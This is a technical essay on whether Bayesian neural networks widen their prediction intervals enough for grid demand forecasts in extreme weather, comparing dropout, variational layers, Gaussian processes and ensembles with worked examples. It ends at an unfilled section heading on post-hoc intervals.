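# Epistemic uncertainty in neural forecasts under extreme weather: when wider prediction intervals are a safety property

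## The claim and the terms it needs

Electricity grids have to match supply to demand at every moment, so grid operators forecast demand a day ahead and use the forecast to decide which power stations should run. Neural networks can make these forecasts by learning from several years of records how demand depends on the weather, the hour and the calendar, and they can output a range instead of a single number. A heatwave or a cold snap puts a network in conditions for which it has few or no examples. Its forecast may then be badly wrong while its range is no wider than usual. One proposed remedy comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats the model's parameters as uncertain. This uncertainty about the model, called *epistemic*, should grow in unfamiliar weather and widen the range, which would warn the operator before the error happens.

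New England had a day of this kind on Tuesday 24 June 2025. The day before, the region's grid operator forecast a peak of 25,310 megawatts (MW), according to ISO New England's *Hot weather updates* (2025). It raised the forecast to 25,800 MW on the Tuesday. Gravelin's *Implementation of ISO-NE Operating Procedure #4 on Tuesday June 24, 2025* (2025) reports that demand in the peak hour reached 26,024 MW, and that the operator had expected that morning to have only 106 MW to spare. In the late afternoon, about 1,060 MW of generation failed or cut its output, and the region ran short of its required reserves for more than three hours. Nobody lost power, but ISO New England's *Summer 2025 recap* (2025) puts the resulting charges at about $97.1 million. In New York, demand that day exceeded even the highest forecast by more than 1,000 MW, according to Grid Status' *Early Season Heat Stressed The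 Eastern Interconnection*.

Monday's forecast for New England was 714 MW too low. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) derives a 90% range for the region's hourly day-ahead forecasts that extends 549 MW either side at every hour of the year. A range of that size around Monday's forecast would have ended 165 MW below the actual peak, though the comparison is rough because the paper centres its range on a corrected forecast. One such miss doesn't prove the range is too narrow, since a 90% range should miss one hour in ten.

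Misses become a problem when they are concentrated in extreme weather. Suppose a nominal 90% range, meaning one intended to contain 90% of outcomes, contains only 65% of them during heatwaves. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) reports about that figure for a network with no Bayesian component. Over a three-day heatwave, the operator expects demand to leave the range in about 7 of the 72 hours, but it does so in about 25. If the misses split evenly between high and low, demand exceeds the upper end in roughly one hour in six, when the operator had planned for one in twenty. If nearly all the misses are high, it is closer to one in three. An operator that holds just enough reserve to meet the upper end is short that often, and finds out too late to start a slow power station or postpone maintenance.

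### Coverage, width and the scores that combine them

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and *width* is the distance between an interval's two ends.

An interval can achieve high coverage just by being wide. A range from zero to 40,000 MW would have covered hourly demand throughout New England's history. Issuing the middle 90% of last year's hourly demands as the forecast every day would give about the right coverage, but no information specific to tomorrow. *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) notes that calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, cannot separate an informative forecast from a calibrated but poor one. Forecasters therefore usually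 aim for the narrowest predictions that are still calibrated, a standard that *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) adopts from earlier statistical work.

Average coverage can also hide poor coverage during extreme weather. If heatwaves make up 5% of all hours, a forecaster that covers 65% of heatwave hours and 91.3% of the rest has 90% coverage overall.

The *pinball loss* puts a price on both width and misses. It applies to quantile forecasts: the 95% quantile of demand, for example, is the level that demand should stay below with probability 95%. For a quantile level $\alpha$, a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$, the loss is

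$$\rho_\alpha(y-q) = (y-q)\,(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{y<q\}),$$

where the last symbol equals 1 if the outcome is below the forecast and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.95$, demand 1,000 MW above the forecast costs 950, and demand 1,000 MW below it costs 50. Networks that output quantiles learn by minimising this loss.

The ends of a central 90% interval are the 5% and 95% quantiles, and their two pinball losses add up to something simple: 0.05 times the width, plus the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, if it does. Raising the upper end by 1 MW thus costs 0.05 in every hour and saves 1 in each hour when demand lies above it, so it pays only if demand exceeds the upper end more than 5% of the time. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) uses this sum as its *interval score*. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the same idea from two quantiles to all of them.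 If $q_\alpha$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\alpha$, the score is twice the average pinball loss over all levels between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\alpha(y - q_\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

Lower is better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is just the absolute error.

### Noise in demand and doubt about the model

Demand differs between two evenings with identical weather because people cook, travel and run machines differently. This spread, usually called *aleatoric* uncertainty, would remain even if the model were exactly right. Epistemic uncertainty arises because many settings of a network's parameters fit several years of records about equally well but can give different forecasts for a day unlike any in those records.

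Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends partly on the model. A forecasting model without humidity among its inputs has to treat the effect of humidity as noise. If the dew point is added as an input, the model can learn some of what was previously noise.

The law of total variance separates the two. Write $x$ for the inputs, $y$ for demand and $\theta$ for one plausible setting of the parameters, in other words one plausible model:

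$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x,\theta)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\theta]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the variance within each model's forecast, averaged across the models. The epistemic term is the variance between the models' mean forecasts, which measures how much they disagree.

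The PJM grid, which serves 13 states in the eastern US, had an average hourly forecast error of 1.60% in July 2026 (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). At a demand of 150 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), that is 2.4 GW. Suppose a grid of this size has an aleatoric standard deviation of 2 GW every day. On an ordinary summer day, half of the plausible models forecast a peak of 149 GW and half forecast 151 GW. Each forecast is 1 GW from the average, so the epistemic standard deviation is 1 GW, the total variance is 4 + 1 = 5, and the total standard deviation is 2.24 GW. A 90% interval under a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, so its half-width is about 3.7 GW. During a heatwave, the models split evenly between 157 and 163 GW. The epistemic standard deviation rises to 3 GW, the total variance to 4 + 9 = 13, and the half-width to about 5.9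 GW.

If that larger spread accurately describes heatwave errors, an interval that stays at 3.7 GW covers about 69% of outcomes, close to the 65% above.

Because the variances add, rather than the standard deviations, small epistemic uncertainty barely widens the interval. Without epistemic uncertainty, the half-width would be 3.3 GW. If the epistemic standard deviation doubled from 0.5 to 1 GW, the interval would widen by only about 0.3 GW on each side.

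The example makes two simplifications. First, it treats the total as normally distributed, although a clean split into two groups gives a distribution with two peaks and an exact half-width of 5.6 GW. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) warns for this reason that variances alone can give an incomplete summary. Second, the example holds the noise constant, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) does in its experiments, so all the change in width is epistemic. Real demand may well be noisier on hot evenings. A network can learn this from past hot evenings and widen its intervals, even with no uncertainty about its parameters. A wider interval in a heatwave is therefore not in itself evidence that epistemic uncertainty widened it.

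Researchers do not fully agree on the two terms. *Position* (2026) finds that definitions vary a lot, especially for epistemic uncertainty, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split itself contains contradictions. For heatwaves, the most important disagreement is whether more data must reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of the usual data removes the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained another way removes all of it. Similarly, a forecaster would learn little about summer demand at 42°C from ten more mild summers, but a great deal from a few days at 42°C. Here, epistemic uncertainty means model uncertainty that *suitable* data would reduce.

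### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the model learned from. In writing about extreme weather the phrase covers three different situations.

The mildest case is a rare input that does appear in the training data. If a heatwave day is one hotter than 95% of days for its month, six years of records contain about 110 of them. A purely aleatoric model could learn from these examples how wide to make its intervals.

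In other cases the input lies outside the training range, and the network has to extrapolate. Whether a given day lies outside that range depends on how far back the training records go. New England's demand on 24 June 2025 was the highest since 2013, so a model trained on the ten preceding years had no examples of demand that high, while one with records back to 2006 had a few comparable days. A combination of inputs can also be new when each input alone is not. *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* (Young, 2026) reports that Britain reached 37.7°C in June 2026, a record for June, and that the grid operator issued its first summer warning of thin supply margins. Britain had already passed 40°C in July 2022, so only the combination of that temperature and the month was new.

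Forecasts can extrapolate well. In the heatwave of 29 June to 5 July 2026, PJM's demand-weighted average temperature and peak demand both set all-time records. Dajewski (2026) reports in *June Hot Weather Operations* that the forecast "performed well" for the peak. It was less accurate over the holiday weekend that followed, when temperature errors and the holiday made it too high. Dajewski also lists "possible saturation" as a forecasting challenge, presumably meaning the point where nearly every air conditioner is already running and further heat adds little demand. A model that continued the earlier upward slope past that point would overestimate demand.

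Finally, the relation between weather and demand can change even when the weather is familiar. The inputs for a frosty January evening are the same before and after a town replaces its gas boilers with heat pumps, but the town uses far more electricity afterwards. *PJM's Summer Search*, an analysis by the consultancy Energy GPS, describes this kind of drift on PJM's grid, where demand is higher than it was on equally hot afternoons a year or two ago, partly because of new data centres. Britain may see a similar change, since Young reports that requests for home air conditioning more than quadrupled during the June heatwave.

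Such changes can push coverage well below its nominal level. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), about 61% of the training period came before a lasting rise in computer use. One model's nominal 90% intervals covered only 82%, 74% and 63% of outcomes on three forecasting tasks. According to the paper, this happened because the model had learned its error sizes at the old, lower level of use.

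The inputs alone can show that they are rare or outside the training range, but not that the relation between weather and demand has changed. Tomorrow's weather forecast contains no information about such a change. Recent demand, which most forecasters also use as an input, may show that the general level has risen, but not how new heat pumps will respond to the first hard frost. An epistemic estimate that depends on how unusual the inputs look therefore cannot detect this change in response.

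### The claim, link by link

The strongest version of the claim, which Debnath and Mia come close to making, is that a Bayesian neural network is safer for running a grid than a model with *post-hoc intervals*, which are built around a finished model from its errors on other data. On this view, the Bayesian network's uncertainty about its own parameters automatically widens its intervals in weather unlike its training data, by enough to keep coverage near 90%, so nobody has to write a rule for spotting unusual days. Post-hoc intervals would not react to unusual inputs.

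This is a chain of five links, and each can break while the others hold.

1. The inputs are unfamiliar. A heatwave may be merely rare, or the weather may be familiar and the demand response new.
2. Epistemic uncertainty rises on them. Haußmann and colleagues note that whether an estimate rises when conditions change depends on the method, since most methods have been calibrated only for data of the same kind as in training.
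3. It rises by enough. In the example above, 1 GW of disagreement barely moves the interval and 3 GW moves it a lot. The models may also share a mistake, and the variance between them leaves shared mistakes out. Too large a rise is a fault as well: on PJM's record day, a huge interval would have bought reserves against an error that never came.
4. Post-hoc intervals do not do the same. New England's fixed 549 MW certainly does not change with the weather, but it is only the simplest design.
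5. The extra width improves decisions. On 24 June 2025 the last demand forecast was 224 MW too low, while the late-afternoon generator failures took away 1,060 MW. A perfect demand interval would not have included those failures. Grids can also lose on both counts at once, as in Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022.

Wider intervals are a *safety property* when they signal that a forecast is unreliable before anyone knows the error. The signal must come early because the useful responses are slow. ISO New England told power companies to suspend risky maintenance at 9 pm on 23 June, some twenty hours before Tuesday's peak. A signal that arrived with the first bad hour on Tuesday would have been too late. The width must also vary from day to day. An interval that is always wide enough for a heatwave might always contain the actual value, but the operator couldn't use it to tell that Tuesday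 will be different from Monday.

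## What Bayesian theory says about inputs far from the data

A Bayesian network's prediction intervals can warn of unfamiliar weather only if its epistemic uncertainty rises enough in such weather. Bayesian theory does not guarantee that it will rise enough, or even at all. The theory is a rule for combining assumptions with data, so where there are no data, the assumptions determine the width of the intervals.

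The rule starts from a *prior*, a distribution over parameter settings that the modeller chooses before looking at the data. Each setting then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the training data $D$. The result is the *posterior*:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

A forecast for a new input $x_*$ averages over all the settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

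$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

Haußmann and colleagues call this the *posterior predictive distribution*. In practice, a program draws perhaps a hundred settings from the posterior, computes a forecast with each, and pools the forecasts.

The integral contains no measure of how far $x_*$ lies from the training data. An interval gains epistemic width at 42°C only if the models that fit the milder days disagree there. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which there are only two candidate functions, and they differ everywhere. Enough data from any small region identifies the right one, leaving no epistemic uncertainty at any distance from the data.

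### One hundred days of demand and two priors

Suppose a forecaster has data from 100 summer days with a mean temperature of 30°C and a standard deviation of 3°C. Demand rises by 1 GW per degree, with noise of standard deviation 2 GW. The forecaster must decide how wide the prediction interval should be for a day at 42°C.

The simplest model is a straight line with an unknown level and slope. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the posterior covariance of the parameters in Bayesian linear regression:

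$$\operatorname{Cov}[\theta \mid D] = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $X$ holds the training inputs, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\lambda$ is the prior variance. If the prior is very vague, the second term vanishes. With temperatures measured from their mean $\bar T$, the level then has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and the slope has variance $\sigma^2/S$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared distances of the training temperatures from $\bar T$. An error in the slope matters in proportion to the distance from the mean, so the predictive variance is

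$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(T-\bar T)^2}{S}\right).$$

With these data, $S = 100 \times 3^2 = 900$. At 30°C, the variance is 4 × 1.01 and the standard deviation is 2.01 GW. At 42°C, the last term is 144/900 = 0.16 and the standard deviation is 2.16 GW. The half-width of a 90% interval goes from 3.3 to 3.6 GW. The epistemic standard deviation quadruples, from 0.20 to 0.82 GW, but the interval hardly changes because variances add and the noise variance is much larger. The epistemic standard deviation would not match that of the noise until about 60°C.

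More mild days would reduce the model's uncertainty at 42°C even further. With 1,000 days of the same spread, the standard deviation there would be 2.02 GW, even if none of the new days was hot. That is correct if demand follows a straight line. If air conditioners are all running by 38°C and demand levels off, the forecast will be too high and its interval too narrow, because the prior was vague about the slope but gave no probability to a curve.

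A *Gaussian process* relaxes that assumption. It is a prior over whole functions, under which the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. With the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, the covariance depends only on distance:

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The modeller chooses the prior standard deviation $s$ and the length scale $\ell$, which sets how quickly the function can bend. After training on inputs $X$, the epistemic variance at $x_*$ is

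$$k(x_*,x_*) - K(x_*,X)\left[K(X,X)+\sigma^2 I\right]^{-1}K(X,x_*).$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. Far from the data, the covariances in the second term approach zero, leaving only the prior variance. With $s$ = 8 GW, the predictive standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{64+4}$ = 8.25 GW, and the half-width of the 90% interval approaches 13.6 GW.

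The length scale determines whether 42°C counts as far from the data. If the hottest training day was 37°C, a length scale of 2°C gives a correlation of 0.04 between demand at the two temperatures, so the data barely constrain the forecast at 42°C. With a length scale of 20°C, the correlation is 0.97 and the prediction interval is much narrower.

The same 100 days are therefore consistent with a half-width of either 3.6 GW or nearly 13.6 GW. They include no observations at 42°C, so they can't be used to determine which is right.

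A wider interval is not automatically better. Far from the data, the Gaussian process's central forecast returns to the prior mean. If that is average demand, the model forecasts average demand at 42°C, about 12 GW below the straight-line trend. Much of the extra width then compensates for a bad central forecast. A modeller can avoid this by including a linear trend and using the process to model departures from it, but that is again a choice of prior.

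### Exact inference in neural networks

A neural network also has a prior over functions, implied by its architecture and its prior over weights. For some networks, this prior over functions is known exactly. An infinitely wide network with a suitably scaled weight prior is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function (the function each unit applies to its input). D'Angelo and Henning use this equivalence to study Bayesian networks without approximation error.

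They rewrite the epistemic variance as

$$\sigma^2(f_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the data and the new input. For the RBF kernel, the first term is constant. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard way of estimating how common an input is by adding up a small bump for each training point. Epistemic uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs, which is what a detector of unfamiliar weather needs.

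The argument fails for networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. By the kernel's formula, their prior variance grows with the squared length of the input vector instead of staying constant, so it depends on how large the input is rather than how unusual it is. D'Angelo and Henning also found no sign that the ReLU kernel tracks the distance between two inputs. In a two-dimensional regression test, their maps of epistemic uncertainty followed the training data well for the RBF kernel and less well for the ReLU kernel. Finite networks gave similar maps under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior closely.

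They also trained infinitely wide ReLU networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The most uncertain digit in the test set got a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This shows that the two groups overlap, but not that digits usually get higher uncertainty than clothing.

The weight prior also matters. In another of their examples, one network fitted the data well under two different weight priors, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them. Readers could not tell the two priors apart from a study that reports only accuracy on ordinary days.

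Finally, they argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict. They fitted data with a known periodic pattern using an RBF kernel and, separately, a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029, with considerable variation between runs), but its uncertainty did not reflect where the data were, because the prior already specified that the pattern repeats. The straight line in the temperature example is a similar case.

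This trade-off is less damaging for a grid operator than it sounds, because the operator needs intervals that match the errors, and detecting unusual days is only a means to that. If demand does keep rising along the line, a narrow interval at 42°C is right. But you can't tell from the model's own uncertainty whether the knowledge built into it still holds.

In a shorter workshop paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) ask researchers to describe the safety-relevant capabilities of Bayesian networks carefully to practitioners. They note that in published tests these networks are often only marginally better than models with no epistemic uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

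### Replies: distance-aware models and ReLU theorems

One approach is to build sensitivity to distance into the network. D'Angelo and Henning point out that cosine activations produce a kernel close to the RBF kernel, at least for inputs with few dimensions. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a more practical design, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). SNGP modifies an ordinary network by limiting how much each hidden layer can stretch its input, which helps inputs that start far apart stay far apart, and by replacing the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. On image and text classification, its uncertainty was competitive with that of a deep ensemble, while it required running only one network.

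The follow-up, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats forecasting as a game against the worst case and argues that the best uncertainty estimate requires awareness of an input's distance from the training data. This supports the critics in one respect, because if a network needs this property and standard designs lack it, being Bayesian is not enough. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), however, SNGP misses the uncertainty between separate solutions that fit the data about equally well.

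Distance is also hard to define for a load forecaster. Debnath and Mia's network takes in 12 features for each of the past 168 hours, or 2,016 numbers. A heatwave pushes some of these values to extremes but leaves the calendar features unchanged. Whether the whole window counts as far from the training data depends on how the model's design weights the features. D'Angelo and Henning warn that the link between epistemic uncertainty and data density probably weakens badly as the number of dimensions grows.

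Earlier work showed that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident if an input is scaled up far enough. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that placing a normal distribution over the weights, even just those of the last layer, keeps this confidence below a limit that is less than 100%.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so along any ray from the origin its output eventually follows a single straight line. From there, both the output and its standard deviation, which comes from uncertainty about the weights, grow in proportion to distance $\delta$. The ratio of the two determines confidence, and it approaches a constant. A larger prior variance lowers this constant, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs.

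The limit on confidence far from the data can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three researchers, attributes this to the variance growing only with the square of distance. The paper adds a Gaussian process that represents infinitely many extra ReLU units and whose variance grows with the cube of distance, so the classifier's confidence falls to chance.

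These results concern classifiers, but the same geometry applies to regression, so a Bayesian ReLU network's intervals should widen without limit as inputs move far from the data. The results don't determine how much the intervals widen at 42°C. In the temperature example, the straight line's epistemic variance also grows with the square of distance, yet 12°C beyond the mean it added only 0.15 GW to the predictive standard deviation. Intervals that eventually widen without limit may therefore still give almost no warning on the hottest day a grid will ever see.

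### Monte Carlo dropout

Computing the exact posterior of a practical network is infeasible, so working systems approximate it. Debnath and Mia combine two approximations, Monte Carlo dropout and variational layers, with random noise in the attention mechanism, and compare the result with deep ensembles.

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. On each training step, a random selection of units outputs zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Usually the engineer turns dropout off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

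1. Feed in tomorrow's inputs and switch off a random 10% of units.
2. Record the forecast.
3. Repeat with a new random selection, 100 times in Debnath and Mia's study.
4. Take the average as the forecast and the variance between runs as the epistemic variance.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed how to interpret dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference, which gave this procedure its theoretical basis.

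A model with one weight shows what the spread measures. Let the forecast be $wxz/0.9$, where $z$ is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Dividing by 0.9 keeps the average at $wx$. The variance between runs is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\,(wx)^2 \approx 0.11\,(wx)^2,$$

so the standard deviation is a third of $|wx|$. It grows with the size of the input, and the number of training days near that input does not appear.

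For the 100 days, standardising temperature to mean zero and standard deviation one turns 30°C into 0 and 42°C into 4. The true weight is 3 GW per standard deviation, and training with dropout shrinks it to about 2.7. The dropout spread is zero at 30°C and 3.6 GW at 42°C, where exact inference in a straight-line model gave 0.82 GW. The dropout spread at 42°C would still have been 3.6 GW if the training data had included a thousand days at that temperature on the same line.

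Debnath and Mia standardise their inputs, so a very hot or very cold hour has a value far from zero, and the size of an input is a rough indicator of its rarity. But dropout can't distinguish an extreme temperature with many training examples from one with none. Its spread also need not widen for an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as a mild summer temperature in January. If the training days fell into a cold group and a hot group with nothing between, the spread in this model would be smallest in the gap.

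Osband and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating every training example does not change the spread of the predictions. The average training loss at any given setting of the weights stays the same, so the best weights do too. A real posterior would narrow, because the copies would count as new evidence. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but it shows a real limitation of a fixed dropout rate, which does not adjust to the amount of data.

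The one-weight model has the same property. Its training loss equals the ordinary squared error plus a penalty of $0.11\,w^2x^2$ for each training day. Both terms grow in proportion as days are added, so more data does not remove the 10% shrinkage of the weight.

A partial answer is to learn the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that it offers no guarantee about the error relative to exact inference. Debnath and Mia tried several rates and kept the one with the best CRPS on validation data. That is a reasonable way to tune intervals for days like those in the validation set, but it gives no particular reason to expect the right width on other days.

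### Layer normalisation in a transformer

Debnath and Mia's network is a transformer, a stack of blocks that let each part of the input window draw on the others. Each block includes *layer normalisation*, which subtracts the mean across a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every unit's value beforehand doesn't change the result. If dropout spread grows because inputs are large, layer normalisation could stop that growth by removing the difference in size.

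*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained to convergence keeps the average output bounded, however far the input lies from the data. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. In the paper's small experiments, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised networks soon levelled off.

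Levelling off helped models that were trained on smaller proteins and tested on larger ones. They explained 0.50 of the variance with normalisation and 0.31 without it. For electricity demand, a forecast that flattens beyond the training range would suit a grid where air conditioning has saturated, but would be too low where demand keeps climbing.

Their theorem covers average output, not dropout spread, so the rest of this paragraph is inference rather than their result. After normalisation, the units have a fixed overall size, so switching some of them off can change later layers by only a limited amount. Transformers also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and their effect on the spread depends on where normalisation happens. If normalisation comes after the addition, it rescales the signal and the dropout noise together, and their ratio levels off as inputs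 grow. If it comes at the start of each block, the residual connection carries a signal that grows with the input, while the noise added to it stays about the same size. A final normalisation before the output would then make the spread shrink for very large inputs. Debnath and Mia do not state which order they use.

A heatwave, however, is a finite input, and it also changes the pattern across units, because temperature rises while the calendar features do not. Normalisation does not remove such changes. The dropout spread in a transformer might therefore rise, level off or fall at 42°C, and only measurement can show which. The theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues do not apply here, because they assume a piecewise linear network, and neither layer normalisation nor attention is piecewise linear.

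### Variational layers and the log-uniform prior

A variational layer replaces each weight with a normal distribution that has its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. On every run, the network draws each weight afresh as $w = \mu + \sigma_w\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right),$$

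where $q$ is the approximate posterior. The first term rewards weights that explain the data, and favours small standard deviations for the weights that matter. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ has moved from the prior. More data strengthen the first term while the second stays the same, so the spread can shrink as data accumulate, which it does not do under fixed-rate dropout.

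With one weight and a normal prior, this procedure recovers the exact posterior. With several weights, the usual shortcut is to give each one an independent distribution, which can remove the widening needed far from the data. Suppose the straight-line model now measures temperature in degrees Celsius instead of from its mean. The intercept is then demand at 0°C, 30 degrees below the mean of the data, and a steeper slope has to go with a lower intercept. Independent distributions cannot represent this link, and the best fit gives the slope a standard deviation of about 0.007 GW per degree, a tenth of the correct 0.067. As a result, the epistemic standard deviation rises only from 0.28 GW at 30°C to 0.34 GW at 42°C, when it should rise from 0.20 to 0.82. Measuring temperature from its mean fixes this in a model with two parameters, but there is no similarly easy fix for a network with many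 interacting weights.

Another difficulty is that Debnath and Mia use the log-uniform prior, $p(w) = C/|w|$. This prior has long been popular with variational dropout because it does not shrink the weights' means in the usual parametrisation. But it is *improper*, meaning that the area under its curve is infinite, so no constant $C$ makes it a probability distribution. Some improper priors still produce a valid posterior, but *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017) argued that this one generally does not, and Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) developed the argument in *Variational Bayesian dropout*.

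The proof is short. Setting one weight of a network to zero does not make the training data impossible, so near zero the likelihood stays above some positive number $r$. The posterior's mass in that region is then at least

$$\int_{-\delta}^{\delta} r\,\frac{C}{|w|}\,dw = \infty.$$

A posterior with infinite mass has no mean, no variance and no intervals.

Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights makes it proper, but the posterior then depends on the cut-offs. In a one-weight example, Hron and colleagues show that moving the cut-offs apart in different ways can make the posterior mean tend to zero, to any chosen positive number or to infinity.

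They also find a problem with ordinary dropout. Its approximate posterior puts all its probability on a set of weights that has zero probability under the true posterior, so the divergence that training is supposed to minimise is undefined. Ghahramani, who helped introduce the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, co-wrote this critique.

The method can still work well. Hron and colleagues show that the training objective stays well behaved even though the posterior does not exist, and suggest treating it as a penalised fit to the data. But the method loses its theoretical justification, because the spread no longer approximates uncertainty about the weights. One remedy is a proper prior, such as the two-level one in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018). Debnath and Mia keep the log-uniform prior, so the case for their intervals has to rest on performance.

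### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble does not use an explicit prior. The engineer trains several networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The average of their outputs is the forecast, and the variance between their mean forecasts is the epistemic variance. This variance serves as a warning only if the networks' forecasts differ on unfamiliar inputs.

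The members of an ensemble don't necessarily make different predictions. Ten straight lines fitted by least squares to the same 100 days are identical, so an ensemble of them has no epistemic variance at 42°C or anywhere else. The table shows how much the methods' results differ on these data.

| Model and method | Epistemic standard deviation at 30°C (GW) | At 42°C (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line, exact posterior | 0.20 | 0.82 |
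| Straight line, independent distributions, raw °C | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Straight line, dropout on the temperature input | 0 | 3.6 |
| Straight line, ensemble with different seeds | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian process, 2°C length scale | about 0.4 | close to 8 |

The first four rows use the same model and data, so the approximation alone accounts for the range from 0 to 3.6 GW. Real networks have many solutions, and the members of an ensemble do disagree. How much they disagree outside the training range depends on the architecture and training procedure.

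Osband and colleagues propose adding a prior by hand. Each ensemble member gets a second network with fixed random weights, and trains so that the sum of the two networks fits a slightly perturbed copy of the data. Training cancels the random part near the data but not elsewhere, so the members differ where data are absent. For a linear model with normal noise, the method draws exact samples from the posterior. It lets the modeller control the width far from the data, but the modeller still has to choose how large the random functions are, as with the 8 GW above.

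### What the estimates leave out

Even when the approximation is good, the variance between models is only part of epistemic uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues list four sources: randomness in training, the particular sample of data, a model that cannot represent the truth, and a change in conditions after training.

Ensembles capture the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) compared this with the uncertainty that comes from the sample of data, which they measured by retraining networks on reweighted versions of their data. Training randomness accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty in a range of classification tasks, and they offer this as the reason ensembles work so well. By contrast, all of the straight line's uncertainty comes from the sample of days. Their theory assumes that the model can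 represent the truth, so it doesn't cover a network whose curve has the wrong shape in extreme heat.

*Position* is more critical of the same gap. It compares several methods with a reference built by training many networks on freshly drawn datasets. On a simulated regression problem, the reference used 20 datasets with 10 random starts each. Every method tested gave a lower estimate of epistemic uncertainty than the reference.

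Errors that all the models share are worse. In one part of the simulated problem, the true function was hard to learn and the noise was almost zero. The ensemble members all missed the function in the same way, so they disagreed little. Each network also learns a noise level from its own errors, so it treated the systematic error as noise. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was therefore high and the estimated epistemic uncertainty low, when the reverse was true.

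Something similar could happen with a few hot days in a demand record. If the network smooths over them and underestimates their peaks, it learns those errors as noise for hot weather, and its intervals widen on the next hot day. Their coverage might even be about right. But the extra width would come from past errors on similar days, as it could in a model with no Bayesian component, and would not indicate whether tomorrow's weather lies outside the training range.

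*Position* recommends treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge. A narrow interval on an unusual day therefore gives an operator only weak evidence that the forecast is safe. Dropout may not even give a lower bound, since its spread at 42°C in the straight-line example was more than four times the exact value.

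## What post-hoc intervals guarantee and how they react to unusual inputs

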